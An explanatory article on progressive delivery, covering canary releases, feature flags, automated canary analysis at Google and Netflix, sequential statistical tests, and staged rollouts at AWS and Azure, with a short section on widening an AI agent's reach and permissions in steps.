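# Progressive delivery, canary releases and automatic rollback, and their use for AI agents

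## What progressive delivery is and how its parts fit together

Progressive delivery is the practice of releasing new software in steps. The operator of a service releases a new version to a small share of its users or machines, compares it with the old version, and then either expands the release or rolls it back. Large online services worked this way for years before the practice got a common name in 2018.

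Progressive delivery exists because testing misses some faults. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter for engineers who run large services, explains that a test environment never quite matches production (the machines that serve real users) and that tests probably don't cover every situation. Google also found that changes to code or configuration triggered most of its incidents. If an operator installs a new version everywhere at once, any faults that testing missed reach all of production.

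### One release from start to finish

Suppose an online shop has rewritten its search page. Its engineers copy the new code to all of the shop's servers, but customers notice nothing because the code sits behind a feature flag, a setting that the program reads while it runs, and the flag is off for everyone. Deploying means installing code on production machines, and releasing means letting users reach it, so the engineers have deployed the new page but not released it. In *Decoupling deployment from release* (2015), the software consultancy Thoughtworks argues that teams should use the two words strictly. Separating the two steps lets engineers deploy often, in small and less risky pieces, while the business side decides when customers see a feature.

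On Tuesday the engineers turn the flag on for the shop's own staff, who tolerate bugs and report them. This step is called dogfooding.

On Wednesday the engineers turn the flag on for 1% of customers. These customers are the canary, named after the birds that miners carried underground because gas overcame the birds before the men. Everyone still on the old page is the control. A monitoring program counts failed requests and measures page speed in each group. If the canary does clearly worse, the engineers turn the flag off, which is called a rollback, and those customers get the old page on their next click. The rollback is automatic if the monitoring program turns the flag off without waiting for a human.

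Engineers wait between rollout steps, even when the first ten minutes of metrics look good, because some faults take longer to appear. This wait is called the bake time. In its guidance on safe deployment, Microsoft considers 24 hours enough to reveal most hidden bugs, provided that period includes the busiest hours. Microsoft says its cloud business, Azure, varies the bake time from step to step so that each change is tested by both office users, who come online in the morning, and gamers, who come online in the evening.

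The new page then goes to 10% of customers, to 50% and to everyone. Each group that receives the change together is a ring. At 1%, the engineers look for crashes and failed requests, which are obvious even in small numbers, and leave subtler measures for larger rings, as Google advises. At 50%, the groups with the old and new pages are equal in size, which gives the comparison its greatest statistical power. Karow (2021), in *A Layered Approach to Progressive Delivery*, suggests one more pause at 70% to 90%, so that the change goes through a peak period before the full release. Karow was speaking for Split, a company that sells software for this kind of rollout. Once everyone has the new page, the engineers delete the old one and the flag. After that, going back requires a new deployment.

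Facebook took much the same path after deciding in April 2016 to move facebook.com to near-continuous updates. Over the next year it extended the new system from half of its employees to 0.1%, then 1%, then 10% of web traffic. In April 2017 it moved all of its production web servers to the system over three days.

### Where the parts and the name come from

In 2009, Ross Harmes, who led a front-end team at the photo-sharing site Flickr, described feature flags in Flickr's *Flipping Out*. All of Flickr's programmers worked on a single copy of the code, which the company put into production several times a day. They wrapped unfinished features in if-statements that checked a setting, which was false in production and true on the development machines. To launch a feature, they changed the setting to true, and code that had been on the servers for months began to run. Flickr also had "flippers",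 which turned a feature on for individual users. Harmes wrote that only the development team got these, because unfinished code could corrupt data, and that somebody had to remove the old version after every launch.

*Continuous Delivery* (Farley and Humble, 2010) describes how to automate the path from a programmer's change to production. It covers two ways of moving users from one version to another. One is the blue-green release, which Fowler also explained in *Blue Green Deployment* (2010). The operator keeps two near-identical copies of production, only one of which is live. They install the new version on the idle copy, test it, and point the router (the device that directs incoming requests) at that copy. If something goes wrong, they point the router back. In *Patterns*, Humble recalls a 2005 project where installation took tens of minutes but users were interrupted for less than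 a second. Because all users move together, a fault in the new version reaches all of them until the operator switches back.

A canary release first moves only a few users or servers to the new version. *Canary Release* (2014) credits its description of the technique to the same book. Microsoft's *Explore CI-CD with deployment rings* also credits the book for its description of rings, which it treats as an extension of the canary. Engineers were using automatic rollback with canaries by 2012. Humble's *Four Principles of Low-Risk Software Releases* describes the "cluster immune system" that engineers built at IMVU. The system watched business measures during a canary, reversed the deployment if any went outside its limits, and e-mailed everyone who had submitted code since the previous deployment.

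The name came from James Governor, an analyst at the research firm RedMonk. In Governor (2018), *Towards Progressive Delivery*, he recalls a talk with Sam Guckenheimer, who was responsible for a Microsoft product for programmers. Guckenheimer's team thought about each change in terms of its "blast radius": how many users it would affect, and in what ways. The team released to internal users in one region first and then widened the circle, and Guckenheimer called this "progressive experimentation". Later that day Governor tried out "progressive delivery" on Adam Zimman of LaunchDarkly, a company that sells feature-flag software, and Zimman liked it. (The post, from August 2018, puts the talk a couple of months earlier. Governor, Harrison and colleagues (2025), in *Progressive Delivery*, put it in 2017.)

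In one of Governor's examples, an IBM engineer said the company could update 1,500 deployments at once because every cluster of machines checked for new code every 60 seconds. IBM chose to update one region at a time instead, starting with Sydney.

Governor half expected readers to object that he had only described continuous delivery. They would have been partly right about the techniques, since canaries, flags and rings were already in use. The 2025 book broadens the term to include operators letting users choose when to adopt a change. Governor and colleagues also quote a definition from the engineer Carlos Sanchez that is closer to working practice: the operator gives a new version to some users, evaluates its correctness and performance, and rolls it back if it falls short on key measures.

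Flags also made rollback more precise. In a follow-up post on RedMonk's site, Governor quoted Karow's example of a deployment with five changes, one of them bad. Rolling back a blue-green or canary release withdraws all five changes, while turning off the bad change's flag withdraws only that one.

### The arithmetic of exposure

The harm that a bad version does is, to a first approximation, a product of four numbers:

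failures = requests per hour × hours until rollback × share exposed × failure rate

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests an hour, a bad version fails 2% of the requests it handles, and the operator needs 30 minutes to notice the fault and roll back. If the bad version receives all the traffic, it handles 500,000 requests in that time and fails 10,000 of them. If it runs as a canary with 1% of the traffic, it handles 5,000 and fails 100. The number of failures is proportional to both the share of traffic and the time the version runs, so a 1% canary that nobody checks for 50 hours also fails 10,000 requests.

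The formula assumes steady traffic and equal harm per failure. Google uses an equally simple model and warns that more elaborate ones tend to need continual tuning for little benefit.

Those 100 failures are easy to overlook because they amount to only 0.02% of all traffic in that half hour and would barely show on a graph of the whole service. In Google's example, a 5% canary fails 20% of its requests, yet the overall error rate rises by only one percentage point, which may be no more than the usual noise. Counting errors separately for each version makes the problem easy to see, because the canary's 2% error rate then appears beside the control's normal rate.

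Suppose instead that the fault affects 1 request in 10,000. The 1% canary still handles 5,000 requests in 30 minutes, so the expected number of failures is 0.5. The chance of no failures is 0.9999^5,000, or about 61%. Even one failure would prove little, because the old version presumably fails occasionally too. Google and Netflix have built statistical tests to judge whether the new version is worse. With so few failures expected, the release would very likely pass.

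| Share of traffic | Requests in 30 minutes | Failures if 2% fail | Failures if 1 in 10,000 fails | Chance that the rare fault causes no failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5,000 | 100 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 10% | 50,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 50% | 250,000 | 5,000 | 25 | practically 0 |
| 100% | 500,000 | 10,000 | 50 | practically 0 |

The new version has to handle about 30,000 requests to have a 95% chance of at least one failure. That takes three hours at 1% of traffic and 18 minutes at 10%. Sending it less traffic limits harm but makes rare faults take longer to appear, so an operator who wants to find them has to wait longer or expose more people.

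How much a missed fault matters depends on how serious it is. Few people will care if the canary misses a fault that makes one request in 10,000 load slowly. But if one request in 10,000 shows a customer somebody else's address, the 10% step produces about five such cases in half an hour, and the 1% step probably gave no warning. Google says in a footnote that its model does not cover incidents such as data leaks.

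### Reach and permissions

An AI agent is a language model that takes a series of actions through tools, such as editing files or sending messages, to reach a goal. A run is one agent's whole sequence of actions on one task. An operator releasing an agent in steps can widen its reach (how many people or tasks it serves) and its permissions (the actions it may take without asking).

In an ordinary release, the operator mostly decides how many customers get the new version, because a feature such as a new search page can do the same things for every customer. With an AI agent, the operator also decides what the agent is allowed to do in each run.

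Suppose the same shop gets 20,000 support conversations a day and tries an agent that mishandles 2% of its conversations. At 1% reach, the agent takes 200 conversations a day and gets 4 wrong. If it can only draft replies for staff to review, those 4 mistakes take up a few minutes of staff time. If it can also issue refunds of up to $50 without approval, they can cost up to $200. At full reach, the agent makes 400 mistakes a day, which means 400 bad drafts for staff to catch or up to $20,000 in wrong refunds.

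The shop can go from drafts for 1% of customers to refunds for all of them by expanding either the audience or the agent's permissions first. Drafts for every customer would reveal rare mistakes quickly but show little about how the agent handles money. Refunds for 1% of customers would test how it handles money, but on too few conversations to reveal rare mistakes. Expanding both on the same day is the worst plan, because nobody could tell which change caused a bad result. Google strongly advises running one canary at a time, partly because overlapping canaries contaminate each other's signals, and the same reasoning applies here.

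Permissions can also make the rollout percentage a poor measure of how many customers an agent can harm. An agent that serves 1% of customers but can edit the shop's price list can harm every customer in one run.

### What the method assumes

The case for staged release rests on five assumptions:

1. Harm grows with the share exposed.
2. Faults show soon, within the bake time.
3. The operator can restore the old state.
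4. The first users resemble the rest.
5. The version that the team tested is the version that runs.

Software teams have had trouble with all of these, and have found partial answers.

The canary and the control often share databases, caches and networks, so a bad canary can damage the control as well. Google addresses this by checking both groups against fixed targets in addition to comparing them with each other. Google also notes that for long jobs such as video encoding, a canary must last at least as long as one job. The same would apply to an agent whose runs take hours.

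Rolling back is easy when the operator only has to point a router back to the old version, but restoring customers' data is harder. Fowler suggests sending transactions that arrive while the new version is live to both copies of production, where the design allows. Humble recommends changing databases in reversible steps, by adding the new fields, running the new version with the old fields still in place, and deleting the old fields only when a rollback is no longer likely. Both techniques protect records that the operator controls, but neither can recall an e-mail that has already been sent.

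Staff are the safest first users of a new release because they tolerate faults, but they are unlike the customers. Microsoft invites a small set of outside customers into Azure's early regions to make usage there more like usage in the rest of Azure. In October 2024, Thoughtworks recommended carefully picking the first 1% of users from different categories.

Humble's rule for the last assumption is to build the package once and move that same package through every test and into production. A team that rents its language model from another company can follow this rule only for its own code.

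## Automated canary analysis at Google and Netflix

An engineer can judge a canary by comparing two graphs, but Google changes its production systems too often to check every change by hand. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes a central program that evaluates hundreds of thousands of changes to code, configuration and data every day. In the same year, Google and Netflix released Kayenta, an open-source tool that other companies can use for similar analysis.

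### How Google's service reaches a verdict

The Canary Analysis Service (CAS) reads monitoring data and does not change production. A separate rollout tool installs the change on part of a service, then sends CAS a request that lists the canary machines, the control machines and the period to compare. CAS needs at least five minutes of data.

CAS then runs a set of checks. Each check applies a statistical function to one metric, recorded over time for the canary and the control, and returns a pass or a fail. One check might test whether the canary crashes significantly more often than the control, and another whether both load a similar amount of data into memory. A request can also cover more than one pair of groups. If engineers change a front end, they may also want to compare the back-end machines that receive its traffic with those that receive traffic from the old front end, because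 a faulty front end can cause problems in the back end.

If any check on any pair fails, the whole evaluation fails. CAS returns PASS, FAIL or NONE to the rollout tool, which then continues, rolls back or alerts a human. NONE means CAS could not produce a result because a system it depends on was down.

Google deliberately left a confidence score out of CAS. If CAS returned "87% likely to be bad", every rollout tool would need its own rule for handling that score, and Davidovič and Beyer wanted that decision made in one place. They also feared that a score built on rough heuristics would look more exact than it was. Without a score, however, rollout tools can't distinguish a borderline failure from a disaster.

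CAS tests whether the canary is meaningfully worse than the control, not whether it is healthy. A network fault that slows every server also slows the canary, and a fixed limit on response time would then wrongly fail the release. Comparing the two groups over the same minutes cancels out whatever affects both. With enough traffic, a statistical test can detect a difference too small for any user to notice, so a check may allow an increase of, say, 5% before it fails.

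Relative comparison works badly for a metric that is normally close to zero, since a rise from one error to three is a 200% increase. It can also make a harmful release look better than the control. Dauginis and Chen's *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* describes outages at CloudKitchens, a company that processes food orders, after engineers changed a data format in a way that old code could not read. The canary showed fewer errors than the control because only the canary understood the new format. CloudKitchens now also tracks orders from end to end during a release, and compares how many succeed and how long they take.

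### Learning what is normal, and the danger of retries

Engineers can use CAS without configuring it, in which case it finds suitable metrics and may run dozens of tests on them. Some of these tests fail on good releases because the metrics are noisy. To discount those failures, CAS keeps a record of past verdicts, grouped by metric, test, program, location and a few other factors. It uses this record to predict the result of each check, giving more weight to recent and similar cases. If a metric has usually failed a test before, CAS predicts another failure and ignores it if it happens.

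If a service's memory use changes by more than 1% in every release, a test that tolerates only 1% will fail each time, and CAS will quickly stop counting it. CAS takes longer to discount a test that tolerates 10%, because a change of more than 10% is more likely to be a real problem. For a new metric, CAS re-runs old evaluations to build a history. If it cannot, it applies the most lenient standard possible.

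All of this assumes that bad behaviour is rare. Suppose a new version crashes twice as often as the old one and CAS fails it. If the engineer mistakes this for a false alarm and keeps retrying, CAS records more failures and eventually treats the crashes as normal for the service and lets the release through. Davidovič and Beyer acknowledge this danger but accept it because some anomalies are intended. CAS needs to adapt when an engineer retries a good but unusual release, and that produces the same record of failures.

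Retries would weaken even a system with no memory. If a set of checks catches a particular fault in 80% of independent evaluations, an engineer who tries three times has a 49% chance of at least one PASS.

Davidovič and Beyer expect the risk to shrink as engineers come to trust the verdicts and investigate failures instead of retrying. When they wrote, some engineers did not trust the verdicts. In some incidents at Google, someone ignored a failed canary and released a broken version. CAS also gave engineers reasons for doubt. If a new version took twice as long per request but did a much better job, CAS flagged it again in each location, because it relied on that location's own history. The developers responded by adding explanations of each verdict that a reader who didn't know statistics could follow.

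### Kayenta: a fresh baseline and a combined score

A server that has just started is often slow because its caches (stores of recently used data) are still empty. A new canary can therefore look worse than production servers that have been running for days, even if the release is fine. To avoid this, Kayenta's users start a third group, the baseline, which runs the old version. Kaul and Phillips explain in *Introducing Kayenta* that operators typically start three machines each for the baseline and the canary, and leave production alone. Kayenta runs within the deployment tool Spinnaker, whose *Best practices for configuring canary* recommends starting both groups at the same time and sending them the same kind and amount of traffic.

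Engineers can test this arrangement by running the old version in both groups. *Canary analysis* (Davidovich and Chamley, 2019) recommends these "A-A" tests, which a well-configured analysis should always pass.

Kayenta's default judge applies the Mann-Whitney U test to each metric. The test ranks all measurements from the baseline and the canary together and checks whether the canary's measurements rank higher or lower than chance would explain. Because the test uses only ranks, one extreme value can't dominate the result, and the data don't have to follow a bell curve.

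The judge then estimates the typical difference between the groups, with a 98% confidence interval. According to Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works*, the judge flags a metric only if the whole interval lies outside a band around zero that extends a quarter of the estimated difference each way. For example, if the canary seems 40 milliseconds slower, the band runs from −10 to +10 milliseconds, and the judge flags the metric if the interval is 15 to 65 milliseconds but not if it is 5 to 75. Engineers can also set a minimum size that a change must reach to be flagged.

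Noisy metrics therefore tend to pass. In one of Spinnaker's examples, the canary is 23% slower and the engineers allow only 20%, yet the metric passes because the interval is too wide. But if half or more of the metrics have no data, the score is zero and the canary fails.

Kayenta combines the results into a score from 0 to 100. Each group's score is the percentage of its metrics that passed, and the total is a weighted average of the group scores. The suggested pass mark in Spinnaker is 95, and the suggested lower limit is 75, below which the canary fails immediately. If the score falls in between, the decision can go to a human.

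If an engineer puts 20 metrics in one group and the canary fails only on error rate, it scores 19 out of 20, or 95, and the release passes. To prevent this, engineers can mark a metric as critical, so that a significant failure on it sets the whole score to zero.

CAS would have failed the same release, because it fails a release on any failed check that it did not predict. That strictness has a drawback too. If 20 independent checks each have a 1% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 18%. CloudKitchens' first system rolled back a release when any check failed, and unreliable metrics caused many needless rollbacks. Its engineers now sort checks into three tiers. A failed "critical" check rolls the release back immediately, a failed "warn" check pages an engineer, and a failed "debug" check is only logged. A new check can start in the "debug" tier and move up as it proves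 reliable.

### The cost of checking repeatedly

Kayenta's rank test has its intended false alarm rate only if developers run it once. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) report in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* that Netflix developers ran the tests several times during a canary, hoping to catch problems early.

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm on 5% of canaries that are no different from the control. Each further look at the growing data adds another chance. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, a 1978 paper on the same problem in medicine, gives the totals for repeated tests at that level:

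| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |

With no limit on the number of looks at the data, a false alarm is eventually certain. Ten independent tests would give a 40% chance of a false alarm, according to Spotify's *peeking problem*, but the actual chance is lower because successive looks share most of their data.

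Lindon and colleagues simulated 100 canaries that were identical to their controls and tested each one after every new pair of measurements, up to 5,000 pairs. Two standard tests, Mann-Whitney and Kolmogorov-Smirnov, gave false alarms in 57 and 64 of them, while Netflix's new method gave none. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) reports a similar result for simulated survey experiments, where continuous checking with an ordinary test produced false positives in about 35% of 1,000 runs, compared with under 5% for a method designed for continuous checking.

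Waiting and testing once at the end avoids the problem, but users then put up with a broken version for the whole wait. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) offers a way out by defining a p-value that remains valid whenever the user decides to stop. (A p-value is the usual measure of how surprising the data would be if the two versions were the same.) For a chosen false alarm rate α, an always-valid p-value satisfies, when there is no real difference:

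P(pₙ ≤ α for some n) ≤ α

Here pₙ is the p-value after n measurements. An ordinary test limits the false alarm rate at one chosen n. With "for some n", the limit covers all the checks together, so an engineer can check after every measurement and stop at the first alarm.

A simple way to build such a test is to divide α among the looks. If the first look gets 61% of α, the second 15%, the third 7% and so on, in proportion to 1/n², the shares never add up to more than α, however long the series runs. Later looks use stricter limits, but they also have more data.

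Netflix uses a tighter formula from the statisticians Howard and Ramdas. For each version, engineers draw a curve showing what share of the measurements falls at or below each value, such as the share of films that start within 500 milliseconds. The true curve lies within this margin of the measured one, at every value and for every n at once, with probability at least 1 − α:

margin(n, α) = 0.85 × √[(ln ln(e·n) + 0.8 × ln(1612/α)) / n]

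The test gives each group half of α. It raises an alarm as soon as the canary's curve falls below the control's, at any value, by more than the two margins added together. This is how large the gap must be for a false alarm limit of 1%, compared with a similar margin that is valid only once:

| Measurements in each group | Gap needed, one test only | Gap needed, continuous checking |
|---|---|---|
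| 1,000 | 10.9 points | 18.8 points |
| 10,000 | 3.5 points | 6.0 points |
| 100,000 | 1.1 points | 1.9 points |

Being able to check the results at any time requires about three times as much data to detect the same gap, but it allows large faults to be detected early. In one Netflix canary, a new version of the app increased the delay before a film starts, and the test detected the change after about 65 seconds. The median delay had risen by between 11 and 255 milliseconds. In another, a bug stopped some devices from playing anything. The test compared the time between successful starts in each group and detected the fault in 11 seconds. Lindon and colleagues say the older tests would have taken 30 minutes or more. Detecting a fault in 65 seconds instead of 30 minutes cuts the harm by a factor of about 28. However, Netflix chose which cases to publish, and the paper does not report how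 often the method misses faults or raises false alarms in production.

Lindon and colleagues compare whole curves because averages can hide the delays that matter most. An extra second is more likely to drive away someone who already waits a long time on a slow connection than someone whose films start instantly. But the margin is the same width everywhere on the curve, so the test is weak at detecting rare faults. If 1% of customers suddenly wait 30 seconds, the gap between the curves is one percentage point. By the formula, the test needs about 370,000 measurements in each group to detect that gap, which is a small number for Netflix but a very large one for most companies.

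A test like this also has trouble ending when nothing is wrong. *Sequential Test for Practical Significance* (2025) notes that always-valid tests can conclude there is no difference only when they reach a maximum sample size, and it proposes a shortened version. Netflix lets developers specify a difference too small to matter, and its test stops once it can rule out anything larger. To rule out a gap of two points with 99% confidence, the test needs at least 92,000 measurements in each group, even if the two measured curves coincide.

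Other methods make different trade-offs. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) used regression to remove predictable variation, which shortened a test on data from a streaming canary. Spotify plans its checks of the data in advance and uses "group sequential" tests. In *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework*, Spotify recommends choosing a method based on whether data arrive in batches or as a stream, and whether engineers can estimate the maximum sample size.

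Netflix's formula also assumes that measurements are independent, but a device that starts ten films supplies ten related measurements. Spotify's *Bringing Sequential Testing to Experiments with Longitudinal Data (Part 2)* reports that standard sequential tests can raise too many false alarms when each user contributes several measurements. Changes in traffic during the day cause another problem. Lindon and Malek's *Anytime-Valid Inference For Multinomial Count Data* addresses it with tests that compare error counts.

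### Error budgets, canary size and duration

Alongside the comparison, Google checks fixed targets called service-level objectives, for example that 99.9% of requests succeed. The failures a target permits are called the error budget. A shop with 1,000,000 requests an hour and a 99.9% target is allowed 720,000 failed requests in 30 days. If a new version fails 2% of requests for all customers, it uses up that budget in 36 hours. An operator can set an automatic rollback for any release that uses up the budget too fast.

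This trigger needs adjusting for a small canary. At 1% of traffic, the same fault uses only a fifth of the failures the target permits, so a trigger on the whole service might never fire, even though the canary's own requests fail at 20 times the permitted rate. CAS therefore scales a service's targets to the size of the canary. Google's model also shows when an operator can run canaries continuously. A service that achieves 99.95% against a target of 99.9% could send 0.05% of its traffic to a completely broken version all year and still meet the target.

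Operators rarely have time to wait for results from such a small canary. A team that releases daily can't run one canary for a week, and a team that releases 20 times a day has about an hour for each. An hour may also miss the busiest period, when many performance faults first appear. Spinnaker recommends at least 50 data points per metric in each run and suggests starting with three one-hour runs. *Kayenta*, from the release automation tool Argo Rollouts, has an example that runs both groups for a single hour.

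When traffic is split evenly among machines, the number of machines limits how small a canary can be. CloudKitchens used to split traffic this way, and a service with two machines needed one more for the baseline and one for the canary, so a quarter of its customers got the new version. The company now sets the canary's share of traffic in its load balancer, the software that distributes requests, and can make it as small as it likes.

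More metrics catch more kinds of fault, but engineers must define and maintain acceptable limits for each one. Google suggests ranking metrics by how well they indicate problems that users notice and keeping no more than about a dozen. Failed requests and response time usually qualify, but processor use often doesn't because it can rise without affecting anyone. Google also warns against metrics that cover a longer period than the canary. For example, an hourly error count for a 30-minute canary includes errors from before the canary began.

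These constraints are tighter for an AI agent, because it produces far less data than a web server. Suppose a new version of the shop's support agent gets 4% of its conversations wrong instead of 2%. A conventional test at the 5% significance level needs about 1,140 conversations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 1% reach, or 200 conversations a day, that takes nearly six days, and continuous checking would require more conversations. Somebody also has to decide which conversations went wrong, whereas a server records failed requests automatically. Dauginis and Chen found that Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions, worked much better than the Mann-Whitney test on small data sets, so the shop would probably want to use it too.

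### Evidence of benefit

Google struggled to measure the value of CAS. The team considered letting a random share of releases continue after failed evaluations to see what CAS prevented, but decided that too many other factors affect an outage's severity for the result to be clear. Instead, they read reviews of large outages and identified those that CAS could have caught with an extra feature. On this basis, Davidovič and Beyer say that CAS has probably prevented hundreds of serious outages and that teams without it have noticeably more. They give no figures for the difference, however, and the teams that adopted CAS may have been more careful to begin with.

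Davidovich and Chamley's post reports the best-known number, an estimate by the navigation app Waze that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all its incidents, including most of those that users notice. The estimate is weak evidence. The post does not explain how Waze arrived at it, how many incidents Waze counted or over what period. Waze was still testing the pipeline the post describes, and a human confirmed every result before the release continued. Davidovich worked for Waze and Chamley for Google Cloud, and their post recommends Spinnaker.

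CloudKitchens reports that its canaries blocked more than 1,100 bad releases between July and September 2025, 82% more than in the previous quarter. The number of canary releases grew by only 28%, so improvements to the checks probably account for much of the rise. Bad deployments had earlier caused well over 75% of the company's outages. Dauginis and Chen say only that many of the blocked releases could have harmed customers. The company tracks false alarms and missed faults, partly by labelling random releases by hand and partly with a language model, but the post does not give the rates, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the blocked releases were actually bad.

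In June 2026, Netflix described a canary for the data in its catalogue. It too gave no rates for false alarms or missed faults in normal operation, according to sysdesign-wiki's *The Data Canary* (2026), a summary of Netflix's post.

Pinterest (2019) planned for two or three people to spend six months building canary analysis on Kayenta, but the work took about a year.

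## Rings, waves and cells at Microsoft and Amazon

Canary analysis tests whether a new version is worse than the old one. Amazon and Microsoft run cloud services from data centres around the world, so their engineers also have to decide which places get a change first and how long to wait before moving to the next.

### One change in Amazon's pipeline

Clare Liguori, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, described how a typical AWS team releases software. AWS's *New Amazon Builders’ Library Article* (2020) announced her account that June, and AWS (2021) reprinted it in comments to NIST, the US standards agency.

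Another member of the team first reviews the code for each change. Nobody has to look at it again before it reaches customers, so the reviewer also checks that existing alarms cover the change and that the team could roll it back. An automated pipeline then builds the software and installs it in a series of test environments. The last of these, called gamma, copies production as closely as possible. Settings and feature flags go through similar pipelines of their own, because a bad setting can do as much harm as bad code.

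AWS divides production into Regions, and each Region into Availability Zones, which are groups of data centres that should fail independently. There were 24 Regions and 76 zones when Liguori wrote. Her first concern is that no release should harm two Regions, or two zones in one Region, at the same time. Updating one zone at a time would be safest but could take weeks, so AWS groups the Regions into waves. Liguori's example has five:

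| Wave | Regions that get the change | Minimum wait afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One with few requests | 12 hours |
| 2 | One with many requests | 2 to 4 hours |
| 3 | Three | 2 to 4 hours |
| 4 | Up to 12 | 2 to 4 hours |
| 5 | The rest | 2 to 4 hours |

The quiet Region limits the harm from a bad change, and customers in the busy one will probably use every part of the new code. Even in the later waves, the pipeline updates only one zone at a time in each Region.

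Each wave begins with a "one-box" stage, in which a single machine gets the new version and handles at most 10% of the requests in its Region or zone. The pipeline then waits at least an hour before updating the other machines in batches, no more than a third at a time, so that the rest can handle the load.

Over five waves, these minimum waits total 25 to 33 hours. Extra waits between zones and rules about when a deployment may start help extend the whole rollout to four or five business days. Most teams don't release at night or at weekends, when engineers take longer to respond, and many also avoid Fridays and late afternoons.

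The new code may go unused during a fixed wait, so the pipeline also waits for a minimum number of requests. Liguori gives the example of 100 requests to one function, which is enough to reveal only faults that affect many requests. If the new version fails 2% of requests, there is still a 13% chance that all 100 succeed. If it fails one in 10,000, the chance is 99%.

Every service has a high-severity alarm in each Region, which goes off if errors, response times or measures such as memory use cross a limit. The pipeline monitors a combined alarm for all the team's services, because a change to one service can break another. It also covers test requests that run continuously, which AWS calls "canaries", though most companies use the word differently. If any part of the combined alarm goes off during a deployment or the waiting period after it, all the team's current deployments in that Region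 roll back. The rollback often begins before the on-call engineer responds.

The one-box stage has another alarm that counts only that machine's requests. Most of these alarms use fixed limits instead of a comparison with a control, so they can trigger the rollback of a good release. That delays the team but does customers little harm.

### Cells and the router in front of them

Waves limit the harm from a new version only while it spreads. To limit the harm from a fault that appears later, such as one set off by a customer's unusual request after every customer has the new version, AWS divides a service into cells. Each cell is a complete copy of the service, with its own machines and database, and handles a fixed share of the customers. According to AWS's *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (2024), its teams have built services this way for more than a decade. If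 a service has ten equal cells and one fails, 90% of requests are unaffected. Engineers can also release a new version one cell at a time.

A router in front of the cells reads a key in each request, such as the customer's number, and sends the request to the matching cell. The simplest way to assign customers to cells is a table that lists every customer, but the table can grow very large and every request depends on it. A table of ranges, such as customers 1 to 10,000 in cell 1, is much smaller, but several heavy customers may fall in the same range.

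The router can also choose a cell without a table. It turns the customer's number into a scrambled number, called a hash, divides the hash by the number of cells and uses the remainder. With ten cells, a hash of 137 leads to cell 7. This spreads customers evenly, but adding an eleventh cell moves that customer to cell 5, and ten in every eleven customers change cells. Consistent hashing avoids most of these moves. In a common version, the router assigns customers to tens of thousands of fixed groups and keeps a small table of which cell holds each group. A new cell takes over some groups, and the others stay where they are.

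AWS recommends adding a table of exceptions to any of these methods other than the full list, which already allows exceptions. An operator can use the table to quarantine a customer whose requests cause crashes, or to give a very large customer a separate cell.

A service with ten cells may have ten times as many incidents, each affecting a tenth of the customers, so cells do not automatically make a service more reliable. AWS expects an overall gain because engineers can test a small cell at its full load and repair it faster. It asks operators whether they would prefer all customers to see 5% of requests fail, or 5% of customers to see every request fail. Customers can retry after an occasional error, but retrying doesn't help when their whole cell is down.

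### Shuffle sharding

One customer can cause an outage for everyone else in the same cell. Suppose a service has eight machines, which AWS calls workers, in four fixed pairs, and each customer uses one pair. If one customer sends requests that crash every worker they reach, both workers in that pair fail, and a quarter of the customers lose service.

*Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding*, by the AWS engineer Colm MacCárthaigh, describes a way to reduce that share without adding machines. The operator assigns each customer two of the eight workers at random, which allows 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs. If a poisonous customer disables workers 1 and 4, only customers with that same pair lose both workers, about one in 28, or 3.6%. Another 12 pairs contain only one of those workers, so 43% of customers lose one worker. The remaining 54% lose neither.

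This works only if customers' software tries the second worker when the first fails. The surviving workers must also have room for the extra load, since a quarter of the machines are still down. MacCárthaigh's earlier AWS post, *Shuffle Sharding*, counts 56 pairs instead of 28 because it treats workers 1 and 4 as different from workers 4 and 1. For the same reason, it gives 1,680 combinations of four workers out of eight instead of 70.

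The benefit grows quickly with the number of workers. Route 53, Amazon's service for looking up internet addresses, has 2,048 virtual servers and gives each customer's domain four of them, which allows about 730 billion combinations. AWS can therefore ensure that no two domains share more than two servers. If attackers flood one domain with traffic, other customers don't notice, and AWS can move that domain to separate machines.

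Shuffle sharding is less useful for releasing software. If engineers install a new version on workers 1 and 4, it reaches customers on 13 of the 28 pairs (46%), although 12 of those pairs also include a worker running the old version. With fixed pairs, updating one pair reaches 25% of customers.

### Azure's stages

At Microsoft, central policies determine how fast a change moves through Azure, and developers cannot set their own pace. Several teams first test their changes together in a shared environment. Each change then goes to two canary regions, which are complete Azure regions that back up each other's data. Redmond Magazine (2020) identifies them as East US 2 EUAP and Central US EUAP, where EUAP stands for Microsoft's Early Updates Access Program. The pilot phase that follows uses a greater variety of hardware, because core storage and computing software can work on one type of server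 and fail on another.

From there the change spreads region by region. Azure pairs its regions so that one can hold a copy of the other's data, and a change reaches one region before its partner. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes the order after the pilot as a light region, a heavier region, half of the region pairs and then the other half. An example in Microsoft (2017) also leaves the heaviest load until last, with Asian regions first, then European ones, then American ones. Amazon instead sends its second wave to a busy Region, which exposes more customers early but is likely to find faults sooner.

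### How Gandalf finds the guilty release

Azure has more than 300 deployments a day, and about 45% of its clusters of machines receive more than one in a day, so when something breaks, any of several recent changes could have caused it. Amazon's rule of rolling back everything one team has in progress would be impractical across all of Azure, because it would stop too many good releases. Microsoft built Gandalf to work out which release caused the problem.

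Gandalf groups error messages into types and uses the past 30 days of data to forecast how often each type should occur. It flags a type if the actual count differs from the forecast by more than four standard deviations. Then it checks when each affected machine received each update. A fault counts as a vote to blame every component updated on that machine before the fault, and as a veto against blaming any component updated in the 72 hours after it, since an update cannot cause an earlier fault.

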